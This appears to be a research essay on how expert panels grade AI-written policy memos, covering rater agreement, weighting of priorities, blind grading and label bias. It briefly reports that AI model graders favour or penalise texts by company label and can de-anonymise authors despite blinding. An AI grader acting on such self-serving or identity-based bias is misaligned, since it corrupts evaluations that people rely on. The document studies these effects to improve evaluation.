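When a panel gives a policy memo a single grade, it is hard to tell whether its members disagree more about law or about politics. Memos mix legal and political questions, often in one paragraph, and add predictions and value judgments that belong to neither category. Graders could be disagreeing about any of these. Many people expect experts to agree more about law because lawyers can check a statute, while political questions can depend on votes that haven't happened yet.

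### Four kinds of claim

The audit memo makes at least four kinds of claim, and graders need different evidence to check each one.

| Question | Example | What a grader can check it against |
|---|---|---|
| What does the law say? | No federal statute forbids state audits | Statutes, regulations and court decisions |
| What would happen? | Audits would delay new models by two months | Studies of similar rules and, later, the actual delays |
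| What could pass? | The bill has a 70% chance of passing | The fate of similar bills and, later, the vote |
| What ought to be done? | The committee should support the bill | The memo's own priorities and its answers to objections |

Some claims fit more than one row. For example, "a court would uphold the bill" is a claim about the law, but it is also a forecast until a court rules. A grader can check whether the memo describes the precedents correctly, but has to guess how judges would apply them.

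*GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) ranks the evidence for checking such claims. The benchmark tests how well AI models predict which AI policies will pass and whom they will help or harm. An observed outcome, such as a vote, ranks highest, followed by an official inquiry and then a credible study of cause and effect. Independent experts come fourth, ahead only of model graders, and they may not overrule a recorded vote or statistic. By this ranking, an expert panel is most useful where no stronger evidence exists. This is the case for most of a memo on a pending bill, so the panel's own grades usually can't be checked against stronger evidence.

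### Lawyers grading compliance with the AI Act

*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant figure on legal graders. It contains 120 excerpts that GPT-4.1-mini wrote to imitate the technical documentation companies use to show that their AI systems comply with the EU's AI Act. Each excerpt describes a fictional system, for a purpose such as credit scoring or exam proctoring, and deals with one article of the Act. Six legal experts (law students, law graduates and qualified lawyers) attended a training session on the Act. Three of them then read each excerpt and scored the probability that the system complied, from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high).

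Krippendorff's alpha was .651, which Marino and colleagues call moderate but too low for strong conclusions. Much of the disagreement came from two experts, one biased 0.92 points toward low scores and the other 0.60 points toward high ones. Without them, alpha would have been .786. The researchers kept both in the main results because dropping graders after seeing their scores is an easy way to make a panel look better.

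Differences in experts' strictness do not explain all of the disagreement. One excerpt, on how a credit-scoring system manages risk, received scores of 1, 5 and 5, a much wider gap than usually separates the strictest and most lenient experts. Experts disagreed most, on average, on the articles about data governance and about accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The latter requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which leaves a lot to the reader's judgment.

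The experts also had less to look up than lawyers usually do. According to Marino and colleagues, courts had not interpreted the Act by September 2025, and the technical standards meant to clarify it were unfinished. A new state law on AI audits would put graders in the same position.

The alpha of .651 could still be too high for policy memos, because the researchers steered a third of the excerpts toward compliance and the rest toward violations. If the real differences between excerpts had been half as large, as they may be among leading models' memos, and the experts just as careful, alpha would have been only about .32.

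Few experts used the option to mark an excerpt as difficult to score. A panel therefore has to compare grades to find contested texts, since it can't rely on its members to flag them.

The best model grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a rank correlation of .86 with the median of the experts' scores. The formula used earlier for the law professors gives an expected correlation of only about .74 between one more such expert and the mean of three, so the model may have been more consistent than a typical expert here. Part of its lead comes from the choice of measure, since differences in strictness lower alpha but don't affect a correlation.

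### What could pass and what would happen

A forecast that a bill will pass can eventually be checked, though this can take up to two years because a bill has not failed until the legislature adjourns. The result is also less informative than it seems, because few bills become law. Le and colleagues found 558 AI-related bills in US Congress records since 2015, of which 14 had become law, so someone who predicted that every one would fail would so far have been wrong only 14 times.

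To correct for this, Le and colleagues use balanced accuracy, which averages the success rate on measures that passed and the success rate on measures that failed. Predicting failure every time then scores just .50. On a collection of measures from many jurisdictions, the results were as follows:

| Information used for the forecast | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| The measure's jurisdiction alone | .86 |
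| The measure itself | .80 |
| The measure and the events that led up to it | .89 |

Knowing only where a measure came from was more useful for forecasting than having a model read it. Models that saw only the titles of 329 American bills scored between .51 and .55, little better than guessing. So a grader who rewards the audit memo for a correct forecast may be rewarding something that any observer of the legislature knows.

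These figures compare models' forecasts with outcomes and don't directly measure agreement between people. Information about recent events improved the forecasts, so a rubric could have graders check, before the vote, whether the memo mentions the events that make this bill more or less likely to pass than earlier bills.

Adding the same information about earlier events lowered all three models' scores on the question of whom a measure would benefit or harm, from .81 to .76 in one case. The test covered only 17 bills, but Le and colleagues offer the sensible explanation that a bill's passage depends on timing, while its effects depend on how the rule works. A good political forecast and a good analysis of consequences may therefore need different evidence, and a single criterion such as "uses relevant evidence" would leave each grader to decide which kind counts.

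Claims about consequences can stay disputed even after the events have happened. For an earlier version of their system, Le and colleagues classified past governance failures by the safeguard that broke down, such as enforcement or resilience. Eight of these failures also had an official inquiry, and the researchers' classification matched its findings in only four. On the Fukushima nuclear accident, for example, the inquiry stressed that the industry had captured its regulator, while the researchers had blamed a lack of resilience. Eight cases is a small sample, and an inquiry can be wrong. But if careful people can't agree on why a safeguard failed years ago, a panel may well disagree about whether AI audits would work.

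### What ought to be done

No outcome can settle whether the committee should support the bill, because that depends on how much weight safety deserves against cost, competition and other goals. One response is to publish the weights. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) does this with a Harvard Kennedy School tool that scores AI policies on five priorities: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. Each priority has its own weighted list of criteria. Under safety and security, for instance, testing requirements count for 25% and whistleblower protection for 10%.

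The scores measure how much a proposal emphasizes each priority, not the proposal's quality. A program compares the meaning of each passage with the items on the lists, but it can't detect whether a passage promotes, restricts or exempts something. A bill that requires outside audits and one that forbids them could therefore get similar scores for audits.

Publishing the weights does not make experts agree on them. Carvão and colleagues interviewed 24 experts, who found the numerical weights too abstract to criticize but disagreed about the categories. Some wanted energy and the environment to be a separate priority, while others saw them as part of industrial policy. They also disagreed about whether overlap between the priorities was a flaw. The researchers set the final weights themselves, guided by the interviews and an analysis of policy texts.

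A shared list of weights does not guarantee similar scores either. The tool gave the EU's Digital Markets Act 50 out of 100 for antitrust and 39 for industrial policy. Gemini 3 Pro, using the same lists, gave it 100 and 2.5. Carvão and colleagues think the commercial models detect only a law's main theme. The tool's scores may also be too close together, since its method tends to compress them, as the researchers acknowledge.

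Explicit weights help a panel mainly by separating disagreements about the analysis from disagreements about priorities. Suppose graders agree that compulsory audits deserve 9 out of 10 for safety and 3 for keeping costs low, while voluntary audits deserve 4 and 8. A grader who gives safety 70% of the weight prefers compulsory audits, by 7.2 to 5.2. A grader who gives it 30% prefers voluntary audits, by 6.8 to 4.8. If they had given only overall scores, their different priorities would have looked like a dispute about the quality of the analysis.

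### Counterarguments and definitions

A panel could also leave the priorities to the reader and grade only how well the memo argues, including how it treats opposing views. Graders may find that just as hard. *Scaling Deliberative-Quality Measurement with Large Language Models* (Liu, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, reports how two trained people scored 200 contributions to debates on public safety in Britain's House of Commons. They judged how well speakers justified their positions, whether they respected social groups and how they dealt with counterarguments.

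| | Gwet's AC1 | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | .78 | .12 |
| Respect for groups | .94 | .25 |
| Counterarguments | .48 | .05 |

Liu had planned to use kappa as the main measure but switched to AC1 because most contributions got the same score, which can make kappa too low. It can also make AC1 too high. About 90% of the contributions got the middle score for respect, so the AC1 of .94 is weak evidence that the two graders could recognize an unusually respectful or disrespectful speech.

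The two graders clearly disagreed on counterarguments. Liu, who had written the scoring guide, gave the top score to 47.5% of the contributions, while the other grader gave it to 1%. Given how often each used the three possible scores, they gave the same score to at most 53.5% of the contributions. Liu gave credit for dealing with an opposing view, even by reframing it, but the other grader required an explicit rebuttal. The guide allowed both readings. Liu proposes a tighter definition with worked examples but does not test one in the thesis.

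The audit memo's rubric had the same problem with its criterion on the strongest argument against the memo's conclusion. This matters especially for political questions, because treating opponents fairly is one of the few qualities that graders with different goals should all be able to reward.

Some evidence suggests that better definitions improve agreement, but it comes from language models rather than people. In *The Model as One Rater Among Several*, Gara (2026) had models place political parties in the Middle East and North Africa on scales from −10 to +10, for example on the role of religion in the state. Once the models had definitions of the scales, the average gap between two models' scores for the same party fell from 2.81 to 2.50 points, and the correlation between their scores rose from .81 to .89.

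That is a modest gain, and Gara explains why more precise wording could not remove the widest splits. One scale, for example, asked whether a party supports the state's basic order, but some parties had helped overthrow one order and now defended its replacement. The models agreed on those facts but disagreed about which order the question referred to. About two-thirds of the disagreement in the widest splits came from such differences in interpretation.

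Many of the other large splits arose because a party said one thing and did another, and some models scored its words while others scored its conduct. Gara now scores the two separately, which worked better for some of these splits than the earlier change did. A panel could likewise give separate scores to a memo's legal, practical and political claims.

### The figures side by side

At first sight, people who judge legal texts do seem to agree more consistently.

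| Texts | Graders | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts essays (1968) | Law professors | ICC .58 |
| Legal research answers | Attorneys | Kappa .64 |
| AI Act documentation (Marino and colleagues) | Legal experts | Alpha .65 |
| Reports on countries in conflict | UNDP employees | Kappa .42 to .57 |
| House of Commons speeches (Liu) | Two trained coders | Weighted kappa .05 to .25 |

The pattern doesn't hold across a wider set of studies. Three Thai bar examiners had an alpha of .36, mainly because they disagreed about one missing statute. Although judging populism sounds subjective, *Populism Meets AI* (Jung, Chatterley and colleagues, 2025) reports an alpha of .955 between three people who scored Turkish political speeches for it. That is higher than any of the legal figures in the table.

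The same project also shows that such a comparison is worth little. Alpha was 0 for British and Montenegrin speeches scored on the same scale. Nearly all of those speeches scored zero for populism, so there was almost no variation to agree about. Each country had only four speeches, so all of these figures are uncertain. But a political panel's alpha can evidently go from 0 to .955 even when the subject and scoring method stay the same.

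The legal figures, by contrast, come from material that favored agreement. The AI Act excerpts were designed to differ, and the legal research questions were ones attorneys could be expected to agree on. Agreement on political questions would probably have been higher too if they had been chosen as carefully, leaving out everything that depends on values or on the future.

Legal claims may still be easier to grade, because graders can look more of them up, but these studies don't establish that. They better support the narrower claim that agreement depends on how much a criterion leaves open to interpretation. Legal experts disagreed most about vague duties in the AI Act, and the two people who scored parliamentary speeches disagreed most about what counts as answering an opponent.

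### The same graders on the same texts

A fair test would have lawyers and political analysts grade the same memos, but none of the studies described so far did this with people. Le and colleagues had language models act as a legal expert, a political expert and three others and choose between policy options in 15 cases. The five split in 10 cases, but each was told to judge only from its own field, so the instructions may have created the splits.

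In a crossed design, every grader grades every text, so researchers can separate how strict each grader is, how each specialty grades, and what graders really disagree about. A single agreement figure mixes these together. The example below uses invented scores out of 10, with two lawyers and two political analysts each grading the legal and political sections of two memos.

| Invented scores | Memo 1, legal | Memo 2, legal | Memo 1, political | Memo 2, political | Average |
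|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer A | 5 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Lawyer B | 5 | 7 | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| Analyst C | 6 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Analyst D | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 7 |

The averages show strictness. A and C are two points stricter than B and D, and since all four read the same texts, the texts can't be the reason. Adding a point to every score from A and C, and subtracting one from every score from B and D, removes this difference:

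| After removing strictness | Memo 1, legal | Memo 2, legal | Memo 1, political | Memo 2, political |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer A | 6 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Lawyer B | 4 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Analyst C | 7 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Analyst D | 7 | 7 | 6 | 4 |

Each group is harder on its own subject. The lawyers average 5 on the legal sections and 7 on the political ones, while the analysts average 7 and 5. Even allowing for this, the lawyers disagree about which memo is better on the law, but all four graders prefer the first memo on the politics, each by two points.

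The lawyers disagreed about which memo had the better legal sections, while the analysts graded the same sections and agreed perfectly. On the political sections, the analysts differed only in strictness. Panels more often have lawyers grade only the legal sections and analysts only the political ones, which here would have made legal questions appear more divisive than political ones. The lawyers may have noticed a difficult legal point that the analysts missed, in which case the analysts' agreement is less informative than the lawyers' disagreement.

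Real scores would be messier, and with two people per specialty, a difference between the groups might only reflect who happened to be in them. A real study would need more people from each specialty. It would also need repeat grading or written reasons, because one score per section can't show whether the lawyers' disagreement is principled or careless. To save money, the panel could all grade the same 20 of 100 memos, divide up the rest, and use the shared memos to estimate each grader's strictness. In AIReg-Bench, only three of the six experts scored each excerpt, so an expert's apparent strictness depended partly on the excerpts and colleagues they were assigned.

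### Graders' own politics

A grader who opposes AI regulation may find fault more easily with a memo that recommends it. None of the studies above measured whether this happens with policy memos. The nearest evidence is about experts who rate political parties. Jung and colleagues, citing Meijers and Wiesehomeier (2023), say that strong prior views about which parties "count" as populist often influence these ratings. A memo gives graders more to go on than a party's name does, so the effect could be weaker, but it may well persist.

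People who worry about this usually propose a balanced panel or narrower criteria. Forum AI, which evaluates AI models' answers on politics and news, uses both and describes them in two undated posts. In the first, *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI*, it says it wants bipartisan representation but not a "perfectly balanced nose count". It looks for people who can state each side's case fairly, and it mixes backgrounds such as government, journalism and academia. It also prefers well-known experts, reasoning that they have a reputation for independence to protect.

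The theory is reasonable, but a public reputation can also have the opposite effect. A former official known for opposing regulation may be reluctant to be seen praising a memo that recommends it. Balancing a panel by party may also fail to balance its views on AI. Carvão and colleagues describe an American debate between people who want to remove barriers to AI development and people who put safety first. An industry lawyer and a safety researcher could take opposite sides in that debate and still vote for the same party.

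Narrower criteria leave less room for a grader's politics. Graders asked "Is this good advice?" can answer based on whether they like the bill, which is harder to do when they are asked "Does the memo estimate what audits would cost small developers?" In the second post, *We're Teaching AI to Think Like World-Class Experts*, Forum AI says it develops criteria from long interviews with experts and has the experts apply them to real answers. It then checks how far the experts agree and revises the criteria until the results match what they would have concluded on their own. After that, model graders take over, and the hardest cases go to a bipartisan panel.

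Neither post gives agreement figures, and in both an organization is describing its own product. Criteria that one group of experts has revised until its members agree may also suit that group better than another. The choice of criteria can itself be partisan. A rubric that covers costs to developers but not accidents prevented favors one side, however consistently graders apply it.

Forum AI and others who run such panels could test for bias directly by adding a second version of each memo to a crossed design. Both versions would be equally well argued, but one would support the audit bill and the other would oppose it. Each grader would see both, some weeks apart and mixed in with other memos. Suppose supporters of the bill gave the favorable version 8 and the unfavorable one 6, and opponents did the opposite. A panel with equal numbers of each would give both versions an average of 7 and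 appear unbiased, even though every grader had scored the version they disagreed with two points lower. If both camps preferred the same version, the more likely explanation would be that the researchers had failed to make the two equally good.

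## Does hiding the author change the grade?

Experts on AI policy often have strong opinions about AI models as well as about AI laws. A grader who knows that a model wrote the audit memo may let that opinion affect the grade, whichever side the memo takes. The usual precaution is blind grading, in which nobody tells the graders who or what wrote a text. But "blind" can refer to several arrangements, which guard against different biases:

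| What the graders don't know | Bias this is meant to remove |
|---|---|
| The author's name and employer | Favoring famous people and institutions |
| Whether a person or a model wrote the text | Prejudice for or against AI writing |
| Which model wrote it | Liking or disliking a particular company |
| What the study is testing | Giving the researchers the result they seem to want |
| Other graders' marks | Drifting toward a grade someone else has given |

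A study can hide who wrote an answer but still show the grader earlier classifications. For example, the lawyer who checked answers about the EU's AI Act started from earlier classifications, so hiding which system wrote each answer would not have made the lawyer's grades independent.

If graders know that models wrote all the memos, a general prejudice against AI may lower every grade without changing which model comes first. The same prejudice would distort a comparison with memos by people or with a fixed pass mark, so hiding AI authorship matters more for those comparisons.

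### What labels do to grades

In the most relevant test with legal experts, Harasta, Novotná and Savelka (*It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI*, 2024) gave 75 Czech lawyers and law students two one-page documents, both written by people, in which a tenant acknowledges a debt. For 39 of them, the shorter document was labeled "AI-generated" and the longer one "human-crafted". The other 36 saw the labels swapped. On a five-point scale, the documents averaged 4.69 for correctness with the human label and 4.21 with the AI label. The effect of the label was slightly larger than the difference between the two documents, which averaged 4.67 and 4.24.

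The label made a difference of 0.31 points among lawyers and 0.62 among students, though the gap between the two groups could be due to chance. Participants saw both labels, highlighted in color at the top and bottom of each page, and the scoring questions referred first to "the AI-generated document" and then to "the human-crafted document". Many probably guessed what the study was about, which may have exaggerated the effect. Lawyers' opinions of AI may also have changed since early 2024.

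In some later experiments, a "human" or "expert" label raised ratings, while an "AI" label made little difference compared with no label. Arguments in *Label Over Logic?* (2026) received an average rating of 3.90 with a human label, 3.14 with an AI label and 3.02 with none. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), the same AI advice was rated about half a standard deviation higher with an "Expert" label than with no label. Short stories in *Know Your Author* (2026) showed the same order, but the differences could have been due to chance. None of these texts was a policy memo, but a study that compares only "human" and "AI" labels, like the one by Harasta and colleagues, can't show which label changed the grades.

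Labels can also affect a text's grade without affecting its influence. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed 3,861 members of the public a news article about a proposed policy. An AI label made the article seem less accurate but did not change support for the policy.

Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, tested 69 readers with training in statistics or computer science, most of whom had or were working toward a doctorate. They rated abstracts of machine learning papers, and about half of them knew who had written each one. Their average trust, on a scale from −2 to 2, was as follows:

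| Abstract written by | Author hidden | Author disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| People, then edited by a model | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| A model | 0.51 | 0.54 |

In the study by Akpinar and colleagues, disclosure hardly changed trust in abstracts written entirely by a model. They conclude that it led to positive trust even in these abstracts. Trust was significantly above zero with disclosure and not without it, but that does not show that trust rose significantly. Disclosure mainly increased trust in the abstracts that people had written or worked on, so the model's abstracts went from most trusted to least. All these differences are uncertain because there were so few readers. The model was also small and old (Llama 3.1 8B).

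Replacing people with model graders does not remove the bias that author labels cause. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), a study of literary style, people chose the AI text 47.8% of the time when the labels were correct and 61.5% when the researchers had swapped the labels. AI models chose the AI text only 29.8% of the time when the labels were correct.

### A false label on a research blog

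One experiment seems to show that admitting to AI use improves a text's grade. Keenan, Koo and colleagues (2024), in *Man vs. Machine*, took blog posts that summarized research on food policy and had ChatGPT write its own versions from the same papers. Each version had the same figures as the original and differed from it by fewer than 60 words. The 366 readers, from eleven countries, included researchers and people who influence policy. At random, they received one of the two versions and a statement about its author, which could be false. Their regression gives these estimates of the share of readers who rated the blog's quality as high or very high:

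| | Told that researchers wrote it | Told that researchers used AI to generate it |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers wrote it | 70% | 60% |
| ChatGPT wrote it | 54% | 65% |

Keenan and colleagues conclude that readers dislike ambiguity about the author, and that researchers can safely use AI if they disclose it. However, the experiment didn't test ambiguity. Every blog came with a clear statement about its author, and the ChatGPT blogs that did badly came with a false one. The experiment therefore didn't test how readers would rate the same blogs with no statement, as is usual in blind grading.

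The evidence for the reversal is also thin. Keenan and colleagues measured quality in five ways, and disclosure changed the gap between ChatGPT and the researchers by a statistically significant amount, at the 5% level, only on the measure in the table. On that measure, the AI statement lowered the share for the researchers' blogs by about 10 points and raised it for ChatGPT's by about 11, so its average effect was close to zero. The statement also said that the authors had reviewed and edited the text and took full responsibility for it, and readers might have graded the blogs lower if it had said only "written by AI".

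### Police supervisors who could not tell

In a study of blind grading by Adams and colleagues, 92 police supervisors made 354 evaluations of 80 police reports. The supervisors had been responsible for approving reports for an average of 21.8 years. According to the ACLU, officers had used the AI tool Draft One for 20 of the reports. The experiment was triple-blind, which usually means that the graders, the people running the study and the people analyzing the data don't know which texts are which. The supervisors did no better than chance when they tried to identify the AI-assisted reports.

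The supervisors saw no reliable difference in overall quality between the AI-assisted reports and the others, and approved about 22% of each. But they rated the AI-assisted reports lower on accuracy, by enough to move a typical report from about the 50th percentile to the 36th. Prejudice against AI is an unlikely explanation, because the supervisors couldn't tell which reports were AI-assisted.

Chance is a more serious possibility. Accuracy was one of six qualities rated, and its p-value was .038. If AI made no difference and the ratings of the six qualities were independent, at least one would have a p-value that low about one time in five. Adams and colleagues also point out that all six estimates were negative, and six coin flips would all land the same way only 3% of the time. But ratings of the same report are not independent, because a supervisor who dislikes a report may mark it down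 on several qualities.

The supervisors also gave AI-assisted reports lower marks for completeness. Draft One works only from a transcript, so it leaves out anything nobody said aloud. The supervisors still approved these reports as often as other reports. A policy panel that only passes or fails memos could miss a similar weakness, so it should also score qualities such as accuracy separately.

Because all the supervisors graded blind, the experiment can't show how much a label would have changed their grades.

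### Anonymous peer review

In scientific peer review, a different field from policy analysis, the main concern is the author's reputation. *The role of author identities in peer review* describes a randomized trial at WSDM 2017, a data mining conference, in which reviewers favored famous authors and top institutions. Researchers have questioned the trial's design, but studies in several other fields have found the same kind of bias. According to *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review*, controlled experiments are rare, often cover only one journal or conference, and can reach incompatible conclusions.

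In *Journal editors' perspectives on the communication practices in biomedical journals*, several editors doubted that anonymity works in small fields, where they said everyone could easily figure out who was who. But one editor had received short, flattering reviews of weak papers by prestigious groups, and said that hiding the authors' names solved the problem. That is one editor's impression, but anonymity could plausibly help even if reviewers sometimes guess correctly. AI policy is also a small field, and a grader may recognize a well-known expert's favorite argument in an unsigned memo.

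### Recognizing a model's writing

Most people, including many professionals, are bad at recognizing AI writing. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026. Average accuracy was 58% for texts used to judge an author's competence, such as personal statements and academic manuscripts, when guessing would usually give 50%. Some readers did much better, including two who rated applications to a physical therapy program and were right 97% and 99% of the time. Akpinar and colleagues asked readers to choose between three kinds of author. The readers were right in 35 of 98 cases, about what guessing would achieve, and recognized only 3 of the 33 abstracts that a model had written from scratch.

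Experience with AI seems to help readers recognize AI text more than knowledge of the subject does. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025), experts (researchers who study language models and people who use them often) recognized AI texts with 87.6% accuracy over about 9,000 examples. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites a similar result for people who use language models daily for writing. Many specialists in AI regulation belong to this group, so a policy panel may recognize a model's memo more easily than the supervisors recognized AI-assisted police reports.

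Language models are far better than people at identifying who wrote a text. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) asked models who had written stories, news articles and op-eds, without giving them a list of candidates. For texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company 98% of the time, though it rarely named the exact version. Some of the clues that it and other models cited were in the punctuation of news articles, where OpenAI's models left out the comma before "and" in a list and Claude put spaces around its dashes. Others were in the arguments of op-eds, where Claude often conceded an opponent's point before answering it, while OpenAI's models hedged their claims.

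A human grader may never notice clues to who wrote a text. But a model grader could still favor its own company's style without names attached, as GDPval's may have done.

Models can identify human authors too, at least those who have published a lot. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the author of 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference, although nobody had published the reviews or their authors' names. If a policy panel uses a model to grade memos by prominent experts, it should assume that the model may be able to identify the authors.

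### Remedies and what they destroy

The easiest remedy is to give all the memos the same format. A program can standardize fonts, headings, dashes and quotation marks with almost no loss. Removing tables or turning paragraphs into bullet points is riskier, because the layout may convey part of the reasoning.

Having a model rewrite every memo in one style goes further but doesn't reliably hide the author. When Desai and colleagues had Gemini disguise the style of private peer reviews, two models' success at naming the reviewers fell from about 41% to 15%. For research papers, though, Claude Opus 5.5's success fell only from 35% to 31%, presumably because the subject and ideas still identified the authors. Rewriting can also make a clumsy memo read smoothly or drop a careful qualification, so the panel would be grading the rewriter's work as well as the author's.

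Matching the length of memos removes another clue to who wrote them and limits the advantage that longer answers seemed to have with the lawyers in JudgmentBench. But shortening a finished memo could remove the analysis that made it better, and padding a short one would penalize its author for being concise. A word limit set in advance avoids both problems, but it hides whether a model writes far too much without one, which a committee chair might want to know.

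Researchers can also check whether the blinding worked by asking graders to guess the author. They should wait until all the grades are in, because the question reveals what the study is about. If graders give an average of 8 to memos they think a person wrote and 6 to those they attribute to a model, they may be prejudiced against AI, or they may have assumed that the better memos were written by people. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) reports that participants found AI texts more readable but assumed that the more readable texts were by people. Randomly labeling the same memos as human or AI would separate prejudice from this kind of assumption.

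Including some human memos without announcing it keeps graders from assuming that a model wrote everything. The Thai study did the reverse, including one model's answers among those of four people. For a policy panel, someone has to pay experts to write memos on the same questions, and if theirs are noticeably shorter or rougher, the graders will soon tell them apart. Some graders may resent the deception when they learn of it. Researchers could tell them beforehand that each memo may come from a person or a model, but graders may then start guessing and apply any prejudice they have to the memos they suspect a model wrote.

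### Less bias without more agreement

Blind grading can make grades fairer while lowering graders' measured agreement. Suppose people wrote half of a set of memos and models wrote the other half, and the two halves are equally good on average. If the real differences in quality and the graders' errors each have a variance of 1, the ICC is .50. If every grader then takes two points off each model-written memo, the variance between memos increases by 1 and the ICC rises to .67. Hiding the authors would remove the penalty and return the ICC to .50.

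Something similar may have happened with the Czech documents. Participants generally preferred the longer one. When the longer document had the human label, 26 of 39 participants rated it more correct, none preferred the shorter one and 13 rated them equal. With the labels reversed, 7 preferred the longer document, 9 preferred the shorter one and 20 rated them equal. Two participants chosen at random from the first group would have agreed 54% of the time, compared with 39% in the second. The human label apparently increased agreement when it was on the document that people already preferred. The study had no unlabeled group, so we can't tell how often participants would have agreed without labels.

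Hiding the author should increase agreement when graders have opposite biases about who wrote a text. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) reports that a Claude model gave higher scores to texts labeled as the work of rival companies' models, while a Gemini model gave lower scores to texts labeled as its own rivals' work. Hiding the labels would remove that source of disagreement, and it could do the same for a policy panel of AI enthusiasts and skeptics.

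Graders can still disagree after a bias they all share is removed. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) had six AI models rate 150 papers submitted to a machine learning conference, changing only the statement about how the authors had used AI. All six models gave lower ratings on average when AI was said to have done all the work. None changed its ratings significantly when AI was said to have only helped with writing, code or research.

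Even when every paper had the same statement that its authors had used no AI, the six raters disagreed widely. Their average ratings ranged from about 4 to more than 8 out of 10, and the rank correlations between them were .15 to .66. They shared a prejudice but had very different standards for a good paper, which hiding AI use would not have changed.

Leysen and colleagues know of no study that has tested whether such a statement alone changes human reviewers' ratings. Researchers could test this on policy memos by randomly labeling each grader's copy "human" or "AI", or leaving it unlabeled. They could then compare average grades to see how much the labels matter, and compare the spread of grades each memo gets under each label to see whether graders also agree more when the author is hidden.

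## Can graders judge work better than their own?

Hiding the author removes one source of bias, but a grader may still be unable to tell what is right or wrong with a text. In GDPval, the newest models beat or matched professionals in most comparisons, so a panel may soon have to grade policy memos that few of its members could have written. Some people think this matters little, because judging is easier than writing. Others think graders reward what they recognize and miss errors and insights they could not have found on their own.

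### Checking an answer and finding one

It takes a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can quickly check that 83 and 97 do. Some policy work is also easier to check than to do. An analyst might spend two days searching federal law for a provision that conflicts with the audit bill. Once the memo quotes the provision, a lawyer can probably judge the conflict in ten minutes. On this view, a panel can grade memos that took far more skill or time to write than its members have.

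This works only if the memo contains something the grader can check. A grader who wants to confirm the memo's claim that no federal law conflicts with the bill has to repeat the two-day search. If the memo leaves out the best alternative to audits, a grader will notice only by thinking of that alternative, so judging omissions can be almost as hard as writing.

Comparing two memos helps a grader notice a missing provision if one memo includes it, because the grader can learn about it there and then see that the other memo leaves it out. Comparison doesn't help if both memos omit the provision.

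### Experts who preferred the models' work

The most striking evidence that experts can recognize better work comes from peer review. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) used 124 papers from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on drafts before journal submission. The human reviews were unusually good. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 65 rated theirs as high or very high quality. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same papers. Ten papers had two human reviewers, so there were 134 pairs of reviews.

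GPT-5.5 did most of the judging, comparing all 134 pairs in both orders. According to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026), it chose the AI review in 132 pairs, and in the other two its choice depended on the order. Three former journal editors each judged ten randomly selected pairs and chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments. At least 104 of the 134 pairs therefore had no human judge.

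The total of 26 does not show how closely the editors agreed. If all three judged the same ten pairs, any two of them made the same choice 73% to 93% of the time on average, depending on how the four votes for human reviews were distributed across the pairs. Corrected for chance, their agreement could be anywhere from slightly below 0 to about .71.

The editors had not read the papers, so they often couldn't tell whether a criticism was true. Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, also relays other critics' doubts about whether the editors knew the papers' fields. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 still preferred the AI review in at least 132 pairs when it had the full paper, but this checked only the model's judgments, not the editors'.

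A separate count of errors is better evidence that the editors chose well. For AI reviews written without web access, 57 of 1,039 claim checks (5%) found a statement that the reviewed paper contradicted, compared with 152 of 956 (16%) for human reviews. Turner (2026) reports in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that the AI reviews also kept their advantage when King and Worthington compared reviews of similar length or rewrote the human ones in the AI's style.

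However, counting false statements does not measure what a review missed. A review could contain no false statements and still omit a paper's fatal flaw. King and Worthington did not measure whether authors who followed the reviews ended up with better papers, which would have been a more direct test.

Other comparisons of reviews are less favorable to AI. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 articles in *BMJ Open* in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. *More Versus Better* (2026) reports that AI-generated writing in reviews for the journal *Organization Science* was lower in quality than human writing and covered a narrower range of topics. Those reviewers probably used many models and prompts, while King and Worthington used one leading model at its highest reasoning setting.

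Law professors have also preferred models' answers to their colleagues'. In a study by Stanford's Julian Nyarko and others, quoted at length in Reason's *Eventually, the Steam Drill Always Wins*, sixteen contracts professors wrote short answers to questions like those students ask in office hours. They then compared anonymous pairs of answers by colleagues and two AI systems from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM. Over 2,918 comparisons, the models' average win rate against the professors was 75%. Only one professor did about as well as the models, so most of the graders were choosing answers that were better, by their profession's standards, than the ones they wrote.

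Some of the 40 questions were about policy, and the models led on those by about as much as they did on questions about cases and doctrine. Nyarko and colleagues also tested whether style could explain the models' lead, and found that length, organization, clarity and similar features accounted for only part of it.

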